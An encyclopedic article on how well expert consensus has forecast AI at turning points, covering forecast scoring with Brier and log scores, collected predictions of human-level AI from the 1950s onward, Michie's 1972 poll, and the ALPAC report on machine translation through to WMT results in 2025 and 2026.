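# The track record of expert consensus on AI at technological turning points

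## What counts as expert consensus, and how a forecast is scored

Expert consensus on artificial intelligence (AI) is the pooled opinion of people who work on the subject, as expressed in a survey, a panel, a joint report or a pattern of published statements. Since the 1950s, researchers have given such opinions on when machines would translate languages, beat the best chess players or do any job a person can, and on which methods would make this possible. Governments have started and stopped funding based on these opinions. Many of the events have since happened and many of the predicted dates have passed, so the opinions can now be checked against what happened.

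Experts on a subject do not always forecast it well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study of politics in which experts predicted outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. The paper also notes that although single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over longer periods. AI researchers might be able to use similar regularities to forecast progress in their own field.

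### Five turning points

The hardest tests of expert consensus are turning points, meaning results after which the field widely revised its view of what AI could do or which methods work.

Machine translation is the earliest case. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English, and enthusiasts expected working systems within a few years. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and most of the American funding ended.

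IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in March 2016.

Deep learning means training neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected computing units, on large amounts of data. Most researchers date its rise to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin.

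Large language models learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and program. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), ChatGPT's release significantly changed how survey participants viewed progress towards human-level AI.

The latest turning point is in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that he found it working with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

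### Experts, agreement and confidence

Studies define "expert" differently. Large surveys usually question researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament whose experts came mostly from academic departments, research labs and think tanks. Half of the tournament's participants were superforecasters, people who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments but usually have no special knowledge of the subject. AI researchers know the field but have little practice at forecasting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give subject knowledge relative to forecasting skill.

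Analysts combine many forecasts into one aggregate, usually the median (the middle answer) or the mean. The aggregate can hide disagreement, because agreement (how close the individual answers are to each other) is separate from confidence (how far the aggregate probability is from 50%). Ten experts who all give an event a 50% chance agree perfectly but have no confidence either way. If six of them say 5% and four say 95%, the mean is 41% but the median is 5%, which looks like near-certainty that the event will not happen, even though four of the ten think it almost sure.

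Yes-or-no polls can make a group look more certain than it is. Nine in ten respondents may answer "yes" even if each of them puts the probability at no more than 60%. "Extreme consensus" can therefore mean either a near-unanimous group or an aggregate probability near 0% or 100%, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

Experts can disagree widely even when their forecasts are summarized as one number. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

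A shift in the median forecast does not show that experts agree more. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved from 2060 to 2047. Newspapers can easily present such a move as a growing consensus, but the median can move thirteen years while the forecasts stay as spread out as before. If anything, a change that large within a year is a reason to doubt that the 2022 forecast had much basis.

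### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Before a forecast can be scored, somebody has to decide, by criteria stated in advance, whether the event happened. This decision is called the forecast's resolution. Tournament organisers therefore write questions that are specific, time-bound and verifiable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that such questions leave out much of the mess of real situations, and that skill at answering them may not carry over to those situations.

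Even a forecast about mathematics can be disputed when it is scored. In September 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, by showing that the equations can break down. The proof relies on a term for an outside force, which is in the official statement of the problem but which most experts leave out when they state it. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* warned that some mathematicians might regard the result as a loophole. A forecast that AI would solve the problem could therefore be scored as right or wrong, depending on which version the question used.

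The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was harder to dispute. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof. A question about whether AI would prove the hypothesis "by itself" would still need a rule for how much human guidance to allow.

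Once a set of questions has resolved, the simplest test is calibration, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Calibration alone is a weak test, as *Calibeating* (2022) shows with two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

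The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates them. It is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the usual form for yes-or-no events:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, xᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The first weather forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25.

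In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts gave the Olympiad gold medal a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The event happened, so the experts score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
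|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored far better than either group on this question, but would do badly over many questions about unlikely events, because the table's right-hand column would apply nearly every time. Because the superforecasters gave a lower probability than the experts, they scored 0.12 worse when the event happened, and would have scored about 0.007 better if it hadn't. They would need about seventeen similar questions where the event didn't happen to offset one where it did.

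Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the probability is p but states q should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The penalty for a moderate error is small. A forecast ten percentage points from the true probability adds 0.01 to the score on average.

The Brier score also barely separates very confident forecasts that turn out wrong, which matters when judging a confident consensus. A forecast of 0% for the Olympiad medal would have scored 1, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.955. The log score, an alternative, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. By this measure, the experts score −2.45, the superforecasters −3.77, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. MacKay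 (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster with that score to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

Both scores give a reason to pool forecasts. Suppose two people give probabilities of 90% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while their average forecast of 60% scores a better 0.16. MacKay explains that the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The gain comes entirely from differences between the forecasters, so a group whose members all make the same mistake gains nothing from averaging.

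### Single misses, dates and baselines

One miss cannot show that a forecast of about 10% was wrong, even though the resulting Brier score of 0.835 is poor. A forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts of 10%, with exactly the right probability each time, still has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. A miss can, however, be evidence for one forecast over another. If another group had said 60%, the outcome was six times as probable on that group's view, and a reader should give that view correspondingly more weight.

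Repeated misses count more heavily against a forecaster than a single miss, provided they are independent. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of three independent events a 10% chance, all three will happen only one time in a thousand. But experts who underrate language models will probably underrate them on every test. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that many people make together because they share an assumption, a source or training. One such misjudgement can produce several bad scores.

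Separating skill from luck takes many questions, even under good conditions. MacKay considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question, competing against a hypothetical rival who knows the true probabilities, all near 50%. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. AI's turning points provide far fewer than 100 questions, and people remember them partly because they were surprising.

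Much of the evidence on AI consists of dates, which are harder to score than probabilities. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that one person may "predict" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another names the year when it seems almost certain. A median date from a modern survey is clearer, because it is the year by which the pooled opinion gives the event a 50% chance. But read literally, "50% by 2047" will score 0.25 whether or not the event arrives by then. To learn more, an analyst needs other points on the same curve, such as the years for 10% and 90%, or a long list of milestones, about half of which should arrive before their median dates.

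Looking only at the resolved milestones on such lists will make experts seem too cautious, even if the rest turn out to arrive decades late. This is because a milestone whose median date is still in the future can have resolved already only if it came early.

A score means little without a baseline, which is a simple forecast that takes no expertise to make. The simplest is a constant 50%, which scores 0.25 on everything. A better one is the usual frequency of the event. Where it rains one day in ten, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, so an expert who scores 0.15 there does worse than the baseline. The same 0.15 would be a good score where it rains every other day, because the baseline there is 0.25. For this reason, MacKay holds that scores can't be compared fairly across sets of events with different frequencies, which rules out ranking forecasters from the 1960s against those of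 the 2020s.

For quantities that change over time, the standard baselines are "no change" and trend extrapolation. A no-change forecast is usually hard to beat, because slow-moving quantities stay near where they were and unlikely events mostly don't happen, but it fails at turning points. Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its successor, GPT-4, scored 86.4% in 2023. A no-change forecast made in 2020 would have missed by about 43 percentage points. Extrapolating a trend can do better, but only if somebody has been measuring the quantity. Before 2026, for example, there was no measure of partial progress towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to extrapolate from.

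### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

The oldest evidence is a set of predictions that researchers later collected from books, articles and interviews. Its main flaw is selection bias, because people who expect much of AI are more likely to enter the field, and bold, early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guesses that drawing on optimistic groups makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that using volunteered statements instead of surveys makes it less than one decade earlier.

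Committee reports have the authority of everyone who signed them, but they seldom give a probability, and their agreed wording hides how much the members disagreed. Bets and match odds back opinions with money, but a bet records the views of the two people willing to make it, who may be the least typical in the field, and odds may reflect the views of the gambling public more than those of specialists. In polls about methods, researchers say whether they think an approach such as neural networks will succeed, often with no date and no test that both sides would accept.

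Large surveys since 2016 avoid most of these problems but are subject to framing effects, which are changes in the answer caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Sarma and colleagues estimate that these effects shift the predicted arrival date of the same kind of AI by ten to fifteen years. Scored tournaments have the cleanest data but cover the least. Few of their questions about AI have resolved, and good calibration over two or three years does not establish good calibration over thirty. Company leaders may know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit, and predicting a short timeline helps with both.

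## Collected predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2012

Only one known survey from before 2005 recorded when computer scientists expected machines to match human intelligence. The record of expert opinion from the field's first fifty years is therefore mostly statements that individuals chose to make in papers, talks and interviews. Researchers have since collected and checked these statements, but made some mistakes in doing so.

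### The 95 dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the best-known collection of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

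The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer to a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for superhuman AI, or for AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years between forecasters, and seven fell after 2100. The time between making a prediction and the predicted arrival of human-level AI was more regular. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work look relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current career. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people expect AI towards the end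 of their own lives, soon enough to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

They also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had placed human-level AI about as far in the future as the other predictions had, which led Armstrong and Sotala to suspect that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, however well the forecaster had reasoned. The similarity does show that forecasters had moved their dates back by about a year for every year that went by.

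Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any data. Experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", work that needs only time and money, from work that needs new ideas. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. Many AI forecasters extrapolated computer power to the level of the brain and so assumed, often without argument, that grind would be enough.

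### A misread column and a smaller dataset

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each forecaster reached the date. In that column, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which meant roughly that the date rested on expert judgement without further argument. As a result, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

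Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouped by the forecasters' occupation. He separated researchers who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
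| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't make the specialists more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years still appears after the correction, but it is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists. Only about a quarter of the predictions by other AI researchers fell in that range.

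AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. The group removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. It dropped Armstrong's midpoint rule, which put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people probably mean much the same by both. Instead, it recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median moved from 2030 to 2037, so it depends little on who codes the predictions.

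Forecasters before and after 2000 expected human-level AI to be about equally far away. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But the first AI researchers were a small group who knew each other's views, so the six predictions may share the same error.

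### Michie's poll of 1972

The one early survey had different results. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence.

Donald Michie directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself, but archival work by Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, largely confirms that he did. In June 1972 Michie gave the same questionnaire, with a scale from five to fifty years, to a small conference of AI researchers at Lake Como in Italy. The sixty-seven computer scientists answered it later.

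Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports the answers to Michie's 1972 survey on when human-level AI would arrive. Of the respondents, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this is further ahead than the median in almost any survey of the next four decades, which was typically 30 to 40 years. The survey form seems to have offered only about five options, so some respondents who thought 35 years likely may have chosen 50.

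The 27% who expected such a machine by 1992 were wrong. The people who answered fifty years were predicting 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, when no machine could yet match an adult in every area. The remaining 42% may still be right. If such a machine arrives around 2032, the median answer of fifty years will have been ten years too early, which would be a respectable result for a forecast made in 1972. The poll can't be scored more precisely because respondents were not asked how confident they were. Michie presented it only as a sample of "subjective opinion".

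Armstrong's procedure turned this whole poll into a single prediction. Grace also found that the original dataset included the poll twice, the second time under the names of two researchers who had discussed it in a 1973 paper. She counts 63 respondents to the poll and only 11 other predictions from before 1980. If all 11 gave AI twenty years or less, a reader who saw the poll as one entry would find one longer forecast out of 12 and conclude that nearly everyone expected AI soon. Counting each person separately would instead show that about 46 of 74 forecasters, or 62%, expected it to take longer than twenty years.

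Counting every respondent separately has the opposite drawback, because sixty-three tick-box answers on a crude form would then outweigh eleven considered, published forecasts. The choice of unit can greatly change the size of the record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, while the cleaned MIRI collection has 65.

AI Impacts compared survey predictions of human-level AI with public statements by similar people. The surveys gave later dates in about half of the comparisons and roughly the same dates in the rest. Survey dates ranged from two years earlier than the statements to twenty-three years later, and AI Impacts puts the typical gap at around a decade.

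### The famous quotations

Michie's respondents were far more cautious than Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, the two AI pioneers whom later writers quote most often. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces the sentence to 1960, though writers often date it to 1965.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. This only partly supports Muehlhauser's doubt, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do every job better, as long as the machines' lead is smallest there. Simon's qualification was about which jobs people would still hold. It did not narrow his claim about what machines could do,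 and that claim failed. He did predict less than HLMI, since he did not say that machines would do everything more cheaply.

Minsky's statements became bolder during the 1960s. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". No machine had done so by the time he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Nothing in the context qualifies the 1967 prediction, and on any ordinary reading of "a generation" it was wrong by the end of the century.

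The most extreme and least reliable quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach, who wrote the article, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor as fit to explore the Moon. Darrach reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable too optimistic and commonly estimated fifteen years, but this claim comes from the same article.

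The British mathematician I. J. Good is a better example of dates that keep receding. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and in 1970 he predicted a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994. Each date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

### Was the hype limited to 1956–1973?

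Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many of the predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956, when the field held its founding conference at Dartmouth College, and 1973, when the Lighthill report led the British government to cut its support for AI research. After that, he argues, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks. In 1984, at the height of that wave, senior researchers held a panel to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter".

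The famous quotations all date from between 1957 and 1970, which fits his account. His view that later writers exaggerate the hype holds for the *Life* article and partly for Simon, but not for what Minsky wrote in 1967. Muehlhauser also shows that the optimism was never universal. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, tried to convince John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that machines would soon do much more. Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it. Two years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods for reasons that Muehlhauser finds largely correct in hindsight, but AI researchers hardly replied.

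Shannon and Pierce show that well-informed people disagreed in the early 1960s, but not how many held each view. Michie's poll gives proportions, but only for 1972, after researchers had seen sixteen years of slow progress. The same people might have answered "twenty years" if asked in 1960.

The evidence that forecasters went quiet after 1973 is weaker. Muehlhauser relies partly on the MIRI collection, which has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolate computer power. But Muehlhauser found several forecasts that the collection lacks. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), for instance, gave dated milestones that put human-level AI in specific fields between 2001 and 2055. Nobody is known to have repeated Michie's question before 2005, so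 the many researchers who published no date in those years may have thought human-level AI was remote, or they may have thought it was closer and learned not to say so in public.

### What a catalogue of predictions leaves out

Most early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI, and those that did were biased towards bold, early dates. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, one cause is that people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. A collection of published predictions therefore cannot show what share of the field agreed with them.

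The searchers also introduced a bias. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned MIRI collection come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI commissioned the search. It had also created the website that published most of those interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the futurist circle. Searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

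Collections of famous predictions are even more selective. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists only forecasts whose dates were too early, so it can't be used to measure how often forecasters were too cautious. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases more evenly, including Dreyfus's critique. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, but confident predictions are also more likely to become famous.

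Catalogues also omit most of what forecasters said about their confidence, so nobody can use them to test calibration. Minsky said "may" in 1961 and "convinced" in 1967, but a spreadsheet of dates reduces each statement to a single year.

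## Committee reports on machine translation and on AI as a whole

Governments and learned societies have often asked groups of experts to assess AI in a joint report. These reports have influenced more funding than any individual's prediction. The 1966 report on machine translation is the best one to check, because it can be compared with sixty years of later results.

### The demonstration of 1954

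On 7 January 1954, reporters in New York watched an IBM 701 computer translate Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, as Hutchins recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004). According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), these rules were enough for about sixty sentences. The rules changed word order, chose between a word's possible meanings, and dropped or added words as English required.

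The program could not have translated a page from a Russian journal. Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, explained that the team had taken a few translation problems, isolated the variables in each and written each rule to handle one variable. In ordinary prose the variables occur together, and a rule that fixes one sentence can cause an error in another.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side of the project, told reporters that within five years, perhaps three, electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He also expected machines to read Russian text directly within three to five years, so nobody would have to punch it onto cards. He estimated that the program might need as many as a hundred rules to translate scientific and technical writing in general.

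By 1959 no computer could do what Dostert had described. His forecast was about five years late if a rough gist counts as translation, and more than fifty years late if the translation has to be good. Georgetown's later system went into service at a European nuclear research centre in 1963 and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1964, where scientists used its rough output to learn what Russian papers were about.

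### Bar-Hillel's impossibility argument

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked full time on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was never among the enthusiasts. His *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) listed what a good translator of a novel needs, including a native command of the target language, knowledge of the author's life and culture, and some creative ability. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of translating literature by machine and was aiming at technical prose instead.

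By 1960 Bar-Hillel had given up on unaided machine translation of technical prose too. His *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) argued that the goal was out of reach in principle. His example, which *Five Generations of MT* calls the best known in the history of the field, is a children's story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen."

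The word "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. If a sentence says that a toy box is in a pen, readers choose the enclosure at once, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Grammar doesn't determine which meaning is right, and no dictionary gives the relative sizes of pens and boxes. A translating machine would therefore need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea Bar-Hillel dismissed as "utterly chimerical".

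He was right that some sentences can't be translated without knowledge of the world. His argument that no machine could have that knowledge was much weaker. He said that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts, since they can always infer more. But people do this with finite brains, so it doesn't follow that a finite machine couldn't.

Bar-Hillel set a fair standard. He used "high quality" to mean the work of an average human translator, mistakes included, so his claim can be tested, unlike Dostert's.

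His longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), argued in one section that commercial translation done partly by machine would soon be attainable. Another section criticised researchers who put too much faith in statistics. Commercial systems took somewhat longer than he expected, and he was badly wrong about statistics.

It is hard to tell how many specialists agreed with Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself in "a small but apparently growing minority" who thought that machines would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), a machine translation specialist at Harvard, accepted the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed the original hopes on propagandists on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

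### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the president of the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. At least two of its seven members, Oettinger and the chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had put doubts on record before it met. Three years earlier, Pierce had asked Minsky and McCarthy whether he would live to see their machines. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), became known as the ALPAC report.

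According to Hutchins (1996), the report had only 34 pages but twenty appendices, some of them as influential as the report itself. He singles out the one in which the psychologist John Carroll measured the quality of translations from Russian. Carroll had raters score sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. To measure fidelity, he had them read the translation first and then judge how much more they learned from the original, or from a careful English version of it. Learning a lot more meant that the translation had lost much of the original's content. The human translations scored clearly better than the machine ones.

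The committee compared the cost of machine output with that of ordinary human translation. According to Pangeanic, a translation company, it found that human translation was cheaper for a document with more than twenty readers. This is probably because a bad translation slows down every reader, while the extra expense of a human translation is incurred only once. If the human version costs H more to produce and saves each reader time worth r, it pays for itself when the number of readers passes H/r. The committee admitted that it couldn't assess the difficulty and cost of having people correct machine output, which later became a large part of the translation business.

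The committee also found no shortage of translators. It suggested that scientists who needed many Russian papers might do better to learn to read Russian.

The committee defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text into useful text in another language without human translation or editing. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee found no machine had translated general scientific text by that definition, and that it saw no "immediate prospect" of one doing so. The committee called the early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging". It recommended supporting linguistics as a science, whether or not that helped translation, and building machine aids for human translators.

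Most American funding for machine translation ended, but ALPAC may get too much of the credit or blame. Writing soon after the report was published, Nelson thought it might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But Nelson found only a few American institutions with projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, so the decline had evidently begun before the report could take full effect. Pangeanic also considers the effect exaggerated and notes that some projects, such as one at Wayne State University, continued.

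### From word counts to neural translation

For twenty years, little happened to contradict the committee's conclusions. Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, judged that computers still couldn't predict meaning, as a colleague had written in 1966. The systems that proved useful had modest aims. The US Air Force adopted the Systran program in 1970 to scan Russian documents, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and few sentence structures.

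The change of direction came from IBM in the late 1980s. Researchers there stopped writing rules and let a computer learn from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e, which the program estimated from English text. P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f, which it estimated from the paired translations. Both estimates required a great deal of counting but no grammar in the linguist's sense.

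Bar-Hillel had warned against this approach, but it offers a way to resolve his example. People often write about boxes in playpens and hardly ever about boxes in writing pens, so a program trained on enough text can select the right reading without an encyclopedia. The early versions couldn't do this because they estimated P(e) from sequences of about three words, which were too short to connect the box with the pen.

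Neural networks removed that limit by processing whole sentences. In 2016, a large survey first asked AI researchers when machines would match a fluent amateur translator. That September, Google announced a neural system for Google Translate that made about 60% fewer errors than its statistical system on simple, isolated sentences. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched human quality in translating Chinese news. Other researchers soon showed that raters still preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences.

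### Machines against translators in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests the leading systems every year. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems and had professional annotators mark the errors in the translations. For each language pair, they put translations whose scores were too close to separate in the same cluster. The human translation reached the top cluster in only six of fifteen language pairs, and at least one machine did better in the other nine.

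The organisers had also used a program that estimates difficulty to pick news articles, social media posts and speech that systems were likely to translate badly. They set whole documents instead of sentences, which answers the objection to Microsoft's result. But a single commissioned translation per language pair is weak evidence of what the best professionals can do, and the texts had to be ones that annotators without specialist knowledge could judge. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. In finance, systems still struggled with long documents in 2025, although they had nearly reached the top of the scale on single sentences.

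Literary texts were the easiest kind to translate and speech the hardest, roughly the reverse of what Bar-Hillel expected in 1954. But the English literary sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers didn't select it for difficulty, although they did select the news and speech samples that way. The result is therefore little evidence that machines can translate a novel like *Ulysses* well.

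The evidence from 2026 comes largely from AI judges. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. Cohere used an OpenAI model to grade the translations because traditional automatic measures no longer agree well with human ratings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also relies on an AI judge, which ranked large general-purpose models near the top and small open ones near the bottom. The paper gives two possible explanations for how the judge treated human work. The judge may reward polish regardless of who did the polishing, or it may prefer corrected machine output, which stays close to the structure of the source, and penalise the freer choices people make when translating from scratch.

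If the second explanation is right, the AI judge scores good translators unfairly. WMT (2026) still plans its main task around human evaluation, and the 2025 results support this choice, since the system that came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair did considerably worse when people judged it. The AI-judged results from 2026 are therefore useful for comparing machines with each other, but much less so for comparing them with people.

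### How much of ALPAC was right

ALPAC's central forecast was correct. "Immediate prospect" can hardly mean more than ten years, and in 1976 no machine produced translations of general scientific text that a reader would have accepted in place of human translations. The forecast would still have been right by that standard if the committee had written "within forty years". Bar-Hillel's bolder claim, that machines would never reach the level of an average translator, held for nearly sixty years and then proved false, at least for general texts in many languages.

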